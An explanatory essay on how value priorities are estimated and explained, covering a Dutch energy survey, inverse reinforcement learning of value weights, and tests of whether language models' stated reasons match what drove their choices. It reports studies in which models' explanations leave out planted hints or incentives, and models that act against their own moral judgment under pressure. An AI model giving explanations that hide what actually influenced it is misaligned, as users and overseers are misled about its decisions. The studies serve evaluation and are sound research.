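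Questionnaires are the usual way to estimate how a person ranks their values, but the answers are often incomplete and hypothetical, and people may behave differently in real life. Priorities also change with the situation, as with the agent that put health above privacy only during a pandemic. A ranking estimated in one setting may therefore give the wrong explanation for a decision in another.

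Combining people's value rankings can produce a ranking that nobody holds. Suppose half the tenants of a building give safety a weight of 0.9 and thrift 0.1, while the other half reverse those weights. The average weight for each value is 0.5, but a manager who explains a decision by saying that the tenants value safety and thrift equally is wrong about every one of them. Liscio and colleagues recommend looking for several consensuses when people form clusters like this. They also distinguish a utilitarian consensus, which stays close to the majority, from an egalitarian one, which minimises the distance to the person furthest from it. The egalitarian consensus protects minorities, but one false report can change it considerably.

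*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses language because actions often leave values implicit, whereas people express values when they justify what they did. A household may install solar panels for the environment, to save money, for both reasons or for neither, and asking is the obvious way to find out. The paper bases this approach on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that someone who values a thing is disposed to treat it as a reason when deliberating. If a choice came from deliberation about values, those values should appear in the person's justification.

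The condition matters because many choices don't come from deliberation. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that intuition drives moral choices, but set it aside because their purpose is to support public participation in policy. The reasons a citizen gives for an option are relevant to policy even if she thought of them after choosing it, but they are weaker evidence of what made her choose it.

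### When points and words disagree

Liscio, Siebert and colleagues tested this approach on a 2020 survey in which 1,376 people advised the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân on energy policy. Each participant divided 100 points among six options, such as "the municipality takes the lead" and "inhabitants do it themselves", and could write a motivation for each option they supported. In total, 876 people wrote 3,229 motivations. Four annotators had found 18 values in them, and the researchers kept the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

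To get from points to values, they first made a table showing which values were relevant to which options. A value counted as relevant if at least 20 motivations for the option mentioned it. Each value's score for a participant is then the total number of points that the participant gave to options for which it is relevant. Someone who gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points gets these scores:

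| Value | Relevant options | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | All six | 100 |
| Cooperation | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 80 |
| Nature and landscape | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1, 2, 3 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 1, 2, 5 | 30 |

Cost-effectiveness is relevant to every option, so it gets 100 points from every participant, however they divide their points. The method therefore ranks it first, or joint first, for everyone, even though it can't explain their choices, just as thrift can't explain a choice when the city pays the fare.

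The researchers compared this method, which uses only choices, with four others that Siebert and colleagues first proposed in a 2022 paper. One uses only motivations and counts how often a participant mentions each value. Another keeps the ranking from choices but uses motivations to break ties. The remaining two correct the table of relevant values for each participant, one when choices conflict with motivations and the other when motivations for different options conflict with each other.

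When a participant's choices and stated motivation conflict, the method prioritizes the motivation. Suppose a participant gives points to energy storage and writes only about cooperation, but the table lists cost-effectiveness for storage and not cooperation. The method then treats cost-effectiveness as irrelevant to this person's support for storage and stops counting those points towards it. However, it only deletes entries and never adds them, so those points still don't count towards cooperation, the value the participant mentioned.

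To test the methods, two evaluators read participants' choices and motivations and judged which of two values each participant ranked higher. Where the evaluators agreed, a combination of the last three methods matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. Motivations alone did almost as well as the combination.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, for three reasons. The evaluators agreed on only 122 (45%) of the 269 comparisons they judged in common. The researchers also chose pairs of values on which the methods disagreed, so the ratio doesn't show how the methods compare on ordinary cases. Finally, the evaluators read the same motivations that the methods used, and nobody asked the participants whether the ranking was right, so a match shows only that a method interprets the text roughly as people do.

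The wording of the options may also have influenced the motivations. Leadership came first on average in the ranking from motivations, but last or joint last in the ranking from choices. Of its 458 mentions, 349 were in support of "the municipality takes the lead", an option that is hard to defend without mentioning leadership. Some of those mentions may have repeated the option instead of giving a reason for it.

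### Whom to ask again

A participant's choices and stated motivation can conflict because a program has misread the motivation, because the participant connects an option with different values than the table lists, or because the participant doesn't act on a value they hold. Asking the participant could show which of these happened, but a municipality can't ask everyone, so Liscio and colleagues propose starting with the people whose two rankings differ most.

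The Kemeny distance measures the difference between the two rankings. For every pair of values, it adds 2 if the rankings put them in opposite orders and 1 if only one ranking has a tie. Five values make ten pairs, so the distance runs from 0 to 20. In each round, the procedure selects the 39 people with the largest distances, obtains the correct value labels for their motivations, and retrains a language model that labels the rest. In the test, the correct labels came from existing annotations, not from the participants.

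This did no better than choosing people at random. With all three strategies the researchers tried, the model nearly reached its best accuracy after training on about 30% of the motivations, and the estimated rankings improved at a similar rate.

One likely reason is that the distance can be large when a participant writes little, even if nothing they wrote contradicts their choices. If a participant mentions none of the five values, the ranking from motivations is a five-way tie. Its distance from a ranking without ties is 10, which is more than the survey average of 8. The procedure did tend to select people who had written fewer motivations than average. Asking them to write more might help, but checking the labels on the little they wrote can't help much.

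### Learning weights from routes

The method in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses expert comparisons and observed behaviour instead of written motivations. It assumes that somebody has already identified the relevant values and that everyone understands them in the same way, unlike the two uHelp groups, which had different ideas of fairness. It also assumes that experts can say how much better one course of action serves a value than another, and that each agent chooses rationally by a weighted sum with no negative weights. This last assumption excludes the irrational choosers that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, as well as assistants that multiply their ratings.

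The method first learns each value's reward function from the experts' comparisons. An expert's answer is a number between 0 and 1, calculated by the same formula as the probability of choosing the taxi, but here it measures the size of the difference. The method then searches for the agent's weights. A program tries a set of weights, calculates how often an agent with those weights would take each action in each situation, and adjusts the weights until the frequencies match the observed agent's.

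The researchers tested the method on simulated agents whose true weights they knew. In one simulation, firefighters balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible even at great risk). The method recovered every weight to within 0.002 and predicted more than 99% of the agents' preferences between randomly chosen courses of action. But the researchers gave the second stage the exact frequencies of the agents' actions, which nobody could get from a limited record of real behaviour.

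The other simulation does include correlated values. Drivers choose routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time). Fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together. According to the published averages, drivers who cared only about fuel took just 1% longer than drivers who cared only about time. These are some of the results, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency:

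| True weights | Learned weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |

In every case, the learned weights led to the same choice of routes as the true weights, apart from ties. But the method assigned sustainability a weight of 0.148 for the first driver, who gives it no weight. The researchers explain that when values are correlated, different weights can account for the same observations. They don't report the strength of the correlation or vary it, so the test can't show how quickly the error grows as two values become harder to tell apart.

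The method succeeded by the paper's own definition, which only requires the learned weights to rank the options as the agent does, even if they differ from the agent's weights. That is good enough for a navigation system that only has to choose a route. But if the system also told the first driver, "I chose this road partly because you care about the environment," the explanation would be wrong. The driver might find this out when a new motorway made the fastest route use more fuel than the others.

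The system could avoid the mistake by asking the driver to choose between a faster route and one that uses less fuel. Until then, it could truthfully say that the route saves both time and fuel, and that the driver's past trips don't show which matters more.

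## Testing the values that language models say they acted on

The navigation system could ask the driver whether fuel mattered, and the driver may well know. Asking a language model about its own choices is just as easy, but it can fluently name a value whether or not that value shaped its choice. Suppose the home-care assistant now runs on a language model, books a taxi and tells the woman, "I booked it for your safety." The assistant has no written weights for safety, health and thrift, so its designer can't check the explanation against them.

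A model's stated reason shows which value it associates with the booking. Its pattern of choices shows which facts tend to go with taxis, which is enough to predict some bookings. A tester can also intervene by changing one thing in the prompt or inside the model, leaving the rest alone, and seeing whether the booking changes. An intervention is the most direct test of the explanation "For your safety" because that explanation implies that the danger made a difference.

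### What stated reasons leave out

Many models write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues warned against reading it as a record of the decision. Freedman and Toni cite that paper in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) for the point that stated reasoning may be only loosely connected to what drove a choice.

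Researchers can test whether a model's explanation omits something that influenced its answer. They plant a cue in the prompt, such as a hint that favours one answer, and check whether the model acknowledges the cue when it affects the answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, did this with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to solve reasoning tasks by reinforcement learning, described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. Chua and Evans also found some evidence that training with reward models makes these descriptions less faithful.

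Later in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 39% of the answers it influenced. *Lie to Me* repeated the comparison and got 74.8%. It suggests that the rates may differ because its hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and its judge accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement. Tests of nominally the same model have now produced rates of 39%, 59% and 74.8%, so any rate a company advertises reflects the test as much as the model. Even at the highest rate, about a quarter of the influenced answers did not mention the hint.

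A similar test could catch a hidden motive in the home-care assistant. The tester tells the model that its maker earns a commission on taxis, then compares how often it books them with and without that information. If bookings rise from 40% to 70% of mornings and the explanations still mention only ice, they leave out something that influenced the model's decisions. The test works because the tester planted the influence and knows that it had an effect. It can't detect an influence that nobody thought to plant, and an explanation that mentions the commission may still understate its effect.

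Hints on exam questions are also very different from moral decisions. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, scores both a model's chain of thought and its final response. The two scores correlate at 0.472, which the paper takes as a sign that the chain of thought is moderately faithful. This overstates the evidence, because two texts by the same model can be of similar quality even if neither gives the actual reason for the model's decision.

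*MoReBench* also describes a stronger test, which replaces the model's reasoning. The model first reasons and chooses an action. It then chooses again after reading a human expert's reasoning, which supports its original choice in one condition and opposes it in another. The supporting condition provides a baseline, since any unfamiliar text might change the choice. If opposing reasoning changes many more choices than supporting reasoning does, written reasons can influence what the model does. But the model might still have made its original choice without the reasons it gave.

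*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) argues that grading models on the maturity of their moral arguments may not measure moral reasoning at all if a model can produce fluent arguments that have no causal connection to its answers. The paper also mentions a 2024 study in which people preferred moral judgments by language models to human ones and were only slightly better than chance at telling them apart. The woman is therefore unlikely to notice a false explanation from its wording alone.

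Asking a model for a reason can also cause it to act on that reason. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) examines models that, given an incentive, act against their own moral judgment. In both models that did this, asking the model to think about what was at stake before it acted moved its choice back towards that judgment. A task of the same length on a non-moral subject had a smaller effect. In one of the two models, OLMo-3, naming the moral norm alone had about a third of the effect of thinking about the stakes, though the interval around that estimate runs from 0.18 to 0.64.

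The OLMo-3 result is less certain for another reason. Only 8% of its runs finished reasoning within the limit of 512 tokens (short pieces of text), so the researchers forced a decision from the unfinished reasoning in the rest. Raising the limit to 2,048 tokens changed the decision in four of the 16 scenarios. Reasoning also reduced wrong choices when there was no pressure, so it may make models more careful in general, as well as helping them resist an incentive.

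In the taxi example, it therefore matters when the tester asks for reasons. If the assistant has to consider safety before it chooses, safety may influence the booking, and the explanation "for your safety" may become true. But a tester who asks before the booking learns little about how the assistant chooses when nobody asks.

### Comparing stated reasons with choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, comparing the principles models state when asked general questions with the decisions they make in concrete scenarios. Freedman and Toni report that the two diverged substantially, and they look for the same kind of divergence within single decisions.

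Their models chose between two options, such as two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had a low, medium or high level of four attributes, which for the drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on everything. The model had to pick one and name the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni then fitted a formula to the model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others:

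log[P(A) / P(B)] = β₀ + Σ β_f × d_f

P(A) is the probability of choosing option A. The difference d_f between the two options on attribute f runs from −2 to 2, and β_f is the weight that best fits the model's choices. The product of the two is the attribute's contribution, and the attribute with the largest contribution in favour of the predicted option counts as the driver of the choice. Here is how that might look for the taxi, with β₀ at zero:

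| Attribute | Weight | Taxi minus walk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.9 | +2 | +1.8 |
| Health | 1.2 | +1 | +1.2 |
| Thrift | 0.8 | −2 | −1.6 |

The contributions add up to 1.4, so the model books the taxi about 80% of the time. Safety is the main reason for this choice, although health has the largest weight.

Across four model families and three themes, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems, but the attribute that the model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. One in four is too low a baseline for judging that match rate, because if two of the four attributes favour the chosen option, a model that named one of those two at random would be right half the time.

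Freedman and Toni also showed the two options to the same model in a fresh conversation and asked how decisive each attribute was, without requiring it to choose. The attribute it scored highest matched the driver 61.3% of the time, so the model that had just made the choice was no better at identifying the driver. The two questions had different formats, which may have hidden an advantage. Still, the result suggests that a model asked for its reason may judge which attribute looks important, much as an outsider would.

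Each family had a thinking and a non-thinking setting. Averaged over the three themes, the named attribute matched the driver in these proportions of cases:

| Model | Non-thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 69.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 47.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% | 69.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 56.3% | 43.6% |

Reports were more accurate with thinking in three model families and less accurate in Ministral. But the two Ministral settings are separately trained versions of the model, and the formula also predicted the thinking version's choices less well. Some of that version's apparent reporting errors may therefore arise because the formula poorly identified what drove its choices.

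Some mismatches also involve attributes that contributed almost equally to the choice. Freedman and Toni divided the choices into quarters by how far the largest contribution exceeded the next largest. The model named an attribute other than the largest contributor in 42.0% of cases in the closest quarter, compared with 11.0% in the clearest. In the close cases, naming both attributes would have explained the choice better than naming either one. The models rarely gave absurd reasons. When the researchers replaced durability with the thickness of the label's border, the models named border thickness in only 0.2% of cases.

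### Values in text and values in action

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps, rather than asking them to choose between two short descriptions. The benchmark has 394 simulated environments and 4,335 tasks, each of which puts two values in conflict. The values come from 28 psychological inventories with 332 dimensions in all.

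The task description never mentions the conflict, which arises from risks and from limits on time and resources. For each task, Dong and colleagues prepared two example solutions, one for each value, with checkpoints where the solutions would show different behaviour. At each checkpoint, another language model scores the agent's support for the value concerned as 0, 1 or 2. A weighted average of these scores gives the agent's adherence to each value. The value with higher adherence wins the task, and a statistical model ranks the values from these results, much as players can be ranked from their games against each other.

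The 14 models that Dong and colleagues tested had much in common. On an inventory of everyday values, average adherence was highest for family loyalty, at 7.54, and lowest for privacy, at 3.59, which ranked among the bottom two values for every model. A home-care assistant built on any of them might therefore tell the daughter more than the woman would like, even if its output described privacy as important.

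To compare values in text with values in action, Dong and colleagues turned the tasks into multiple-choice questions and gave them to four of the models. The table lists the rankings of five moral concerns, from highest to lowest, and the last column gives the number of pairs, out of ten, that changed order.

| Model | Multiple choice | Agent tasks | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Care, fairness, loyalty, purity, authority | Loyalty, care, fairness, purity, authority | 2 |
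| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Care, fairness, loyalty, purity, authority | Fairness, authority, care, loyalty, purity | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Authority, care, loyalty, purity, fairness | Care, loyalty, fairness, purity, authority | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Loyalty, authority, care, fairness, purity | Fairness, loyalty, purity, authority, care | 5 |

Two unrelated rankings of five items disagree on five of the ten pairs on average. For DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4, the written answers therefore predicted what the agent would put first no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave identical rankings in their written answers but different ones when they acted. The comparison covers only five concerns, and concerns with nearly equal scores can swap places in a ranking.

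The difference may have another cause besides the switch from answering to acting. The multiple-choice version lists the conflicting behaviours side by side, whereas the agent has to identify the conflict as it works. A model might apply the same priorities in both cases but, as an agent, fail to detect that a shortcut exposes somebody's data.

An agent's behaviour also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. Dong and colleagues ran three models in several harnesses and compared their adherence scores, which run up to 10. For 74% of the 93 combinations of model and value, the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 1 point. OpenAI's Codex harness, for example, lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67. An explanation such as "the model values caution" could therefore stop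 being true when a company uses the same model in a different product.

A high score also doesn't show that the agent acted for the sake of that value, since the same behaviour may support several values. The model that writes the scoring rules is told that one action can express different values and that it should use the context, but this helps only if the context distinguishes them.

### Changing one fact, then two

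Besides fitting a formula to the model's choices, Freedman and Toni removed attributes from the descriptions to see whether the choices changed. They did this for 314 cases in which the model had named one attribute and the formula had identified another as driving the choice. Removing the formula's attribute changed 59.2% of the choices, while removing the one the model named changed 36.0%. When they instead set the attribute to medium for both options, the figures were 59.6% and 30.6%.

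The stated attribute thus had less effect on average than the one the formula picked. Some of the changes may be noise, since a model can change its answer when only the wording order or the random sampling changes. Two runs of the same problem that differed only in those ways agreed on the choice 73.3% of the time. The difference between the two removal rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

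In the other 128 of the 314 cases, removing the attribute the formula picked changed nothing. The formula may have picked the wrong attribute, or the choice may have been overdetermined, with another attribute enough by itself. Removing one attribute at a time can't distinguish these possibilities.

A two-by-two test can. The tester writes four versions of the taxi request, which differ in a fact about safety and a fact about health. The pavement is either icy or gritted, and the woman's doctor has either warned her that cold air is bad for her lungs or told her that her lungs are fine. Each version runs many times. The table shows the percentage of runs in which four imaginary assistants book a taxi:

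| Assistant | Neither fact | Ice only | Weak lungs only | Both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either fact is enough | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Both facts are necessary | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Only the ice matters | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Neither fact matters | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

If the tester starts with both facts and removes one, bookings stay at 90% both for the assistant that needs only one fact and for the assistant that ignores both, perhaps because it is following a taxi contract. To tell the two assistants apart, the tester must remove both facts. Bookings then fall to 10% for the first assistant and stay at 90% for the second.

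The interaction index is the joint effect of the two facts minus the sum of their separate effects. It is −80 points when either fact is enough, +80 when both are necessary, and 0 for the other two assistants. With 100 runs of each version, the estimate of −80 would have a standard error of about 6 points, so a small test is enough to detect an interaction of this size.

However, a negative interaction doesn't prove that the assistant treats safety and health as overlapping, because a percentage cannot rise above 100. Suppose the assistant works like Freedman and Toni's formula, which adds contributions in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of booking. Either fact alone raises the booking rate from 10% to 90%, or from −2.2 to 2.2 in log-odds, so each fact adds 4.4. Both together bring the total to 6.6, or 99.9%. The interaction is then about −70 percentage points, even though the contributions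 add up exactly in log-odds.

The tester can separate these cases by raising the fare. If the higher fare lowers the log-odds of booking by 4.4, an assistant that adds the effects of the two facts books 10% of the time with either fact alone and 90% with both. An assistant that counts the two facts only once books 10% of the time in all three versions. At the old fare, the tester would have had to distinguish a booking rate of 90% from one of 99.9%.

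Each of the four versions has to state separately whether there is ice and whether the air is cold, because the two usually occur together. If the tester deletes the sentence about ice instead of replacing it, the model may still treat a January pavement as icy. The order of the facts may also matter, so the tester should run each version in both orders.

A tester could use the same four versions to score the assistant's explanations, instead of asking a judge whether they sound plausible. If the pavement is gritted and weak lungs are the only reason left for the decision, an assistant that says "for your safety" has named the wrong value. When both facts are present and either is enough for the decision, the explanation should name both values.

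Even so, the test shows only that a fact affected the choice, and the tester still has to identify the value behind it. The model might respond to the word "ice" because its training data often mention ice together with taxis. To find out whether it responds to danger, the tester can replace the ice with wet leaves, a broken streetlight or roadworks. If the model chooses a taxi in each of these cases, but not when the ice is far from her route, then "for your safety" is a much better explanation than "because you mentioned ice."

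### Strengthening one value inside a model

A researcher can also change a model's internal state directly. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, and activation steering adds another list, called a direction, to push the output a certain way. One method finds a direction for social justice by running a model once with an instruction to emphasise social justice and once with a neutral one, then taking the average difference between the two internal states. If strengthening one value also strengthens others, the researcher can't credit the change in the answer to that value alone.

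Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, measured this spill-over for four values in answers to questions about climate change: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and the interests of future generations. The directions they found for these values overlapped heavily. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), most methods gave pairs of directions scores between 0.70 and 0.85.

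Suppose that the directions for safety and health have an overlap of 0.7. Adding one unit of safety then moves the internal state by 0.7 units along health as well. Pan and colleagues correct for this by calculating how much of every direction to add so that only the intended value moves:

α = G⁻¹w

G is the table of overlaps, w is the emphasis the user wants on each value, and α is how much of each direction to add. To move safety by one unit and health by none, the formula adds 1.96 units of the safety direction and subtracts 1.37 units of the health direction. Health then moves by 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37, which is zero apart from rounding.

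What matters for an explanation is whether the text changes. Another language model compared steered answers with unsteered ones and judged which put more emphasis on a given value, so 50% means no difference. These are the results for a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters, on 200 questions:

| | Intended value | Average of the other three values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the correction | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
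| With the correction | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

Pan and colleagues call the uncorrected spill-over substantial, which is true inside the model. In the text, however, the other values stayed at about 50%, so steering did not strengthen them on average. The correction raised the intended value by only 1.6 points and lowered the others by 6.5, so most of its benefit comes from weakening values that nobody had asked to weaken, which is a different kind of spill-over. These averages can also hide opposite effects, since one of the three other values may rise while another falls.

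The problem is clearer in individual answers. Someone asked how to get a landlord to install better insulation, and the researchers steered the model towards accuracy. The answer argued from cost savings and property values without the correction, but recommended measuring the insulation and taking photographs as evidence with it. Its accuracy rating rose from 3 to 5 out of 5, and its economics rating fell from 3 to 0.

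The effects were smaller in a larger Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For the same type of direction, the difference between the intended value and the others was 1.0 point without the correction and 3.4 with it. Instructing the small model to emphasise a value worked about as well as corrected steering, giving a difference of 16.9 points between that value and the others. Two judges agreed only moderately on individual answers, so these results are better evidence about averages than about any single explanation.

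The same experiments are relevant to attempts to read a model's values from its internal state. Pan and colleagues trained probes, simple programs that use the model's internal numbers to detect whether a question involves a value. The probes' directions had almost nothing in common with the directions obtained from instructions. So if a probe detected "safety" on an icy morning, that would show that the model had registered a safety question, but not that safety influenced the booking.

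Pan and colleagues' results don't support their stronger claim that the probes' directions are causally inert. Steering with those directions raised the intended value to 55.5%, slightly more than steering with the uncorrected directions from instructions did. A direction that detects a value can evidently differ a great deal from one that causes it and still have some effect, so a tester has to measure the effect each time.

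*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering a model along either of two dimensions of cultural values also shifted it along the other. It measures this spill-over by dividing the unintended movement by the intended movement, so a ratio of 1 means that the model moved equally far along both dimensions. The researchers note that the two dimensions are also related among people, with a correlation of 0.474 across countries in the World Values Survey. The model may therefore have learned a real connection, but we can't use a correlation across countries to determine which value moved a particular answer.

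Instructing a model to favour one value can also change how it acts on others. Dong and colleagues told Kimi K2.5, running in the Codex harness, to rank authority first, then fairness, purity, care and loyalty. Its adherence to authority rose from 2.7 to 10.0, but its adherence to purity fell from 5.6 to 1.3, even though the instruction ranked purity third of the five. The benchmark's design may explain part of this drop, because each task sets two values against each other and a gain for authority can be a loss for the other value. A company that strengthens one value in its assistant should therefore test the others before attributing the new behaviour to that value alone.

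### Whether a model has values to credit

Some people will object that this testing is misguided because a language model produces likely text and cares about nothing, so it has no values to credit. If they are right, the explanation "for your safety" would be false for every language model, whatever experiments showed.

One reply is that crediting a model with a value requires much less than the model caring. The woman wants to know when the next taxi will come and what she could change to stop it. For that, the explanation has to identify a stable, testable influence on the model's choices. If the model reliably chooses a taxi when the route is dangerous and a walk when it isn't, "for your safety" is explanation enough for her purposes, whether or not the model feels anything about her falling.

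Freedman and Toni take a similar approach to belief, drawing on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's superficialism. On this view, believing something depends on stable patterns in outward behaviour and related dispositions, whatever the underlying architecture. The models in their tests behaved as if they had priorities among the attributes, so Freedman and Toni credit them with a weak form of "superficial belief". They limit this claim to simple choices between two options and note that it falls short of stricter standards, including Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein's requirements of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

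The reply has to require more than a stable influence. A model's tendency to choose whichever option comes first in the prompt is stable and testable, but nobody would call it a value. A value also has to connect cases that look different. Ice, wet leaves and roadworks share few words, but somebody could get hurt in each case. A model that treats them alike for that reason, rather than reacting only to the word "ice", has something that functions as a concern for safety.

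The objection is still partly right when an influence is too unstable to count as a value. A value is supposed to last and to apply across many situations, but an agent's priorities can change with its harness, and a model's choice can change with the order of the attributes. If the home-care assistant protects the woman from falls only when the prompt mentions danger before cost, it is misleading to say that it values her safety. A tester could still make the narrower claim that the warning about ice led to this morning's taxi, and could check it with the four versions of the prompt.

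How much we can claim in an explanation therefore depends on how far the influence extends. "Because you mentioned the ice" is justified only if that fact made a difference to the decision. "For your safety" is justified only if different dangers have similar effects. "I always put your safety first" is justified only if those effects also persist when the wording, fare and harness change, and if safety outweighs every competing value the assistant is likely to encounter. A language model can write this third claim more easily than the other two, but it is the hardest to test.
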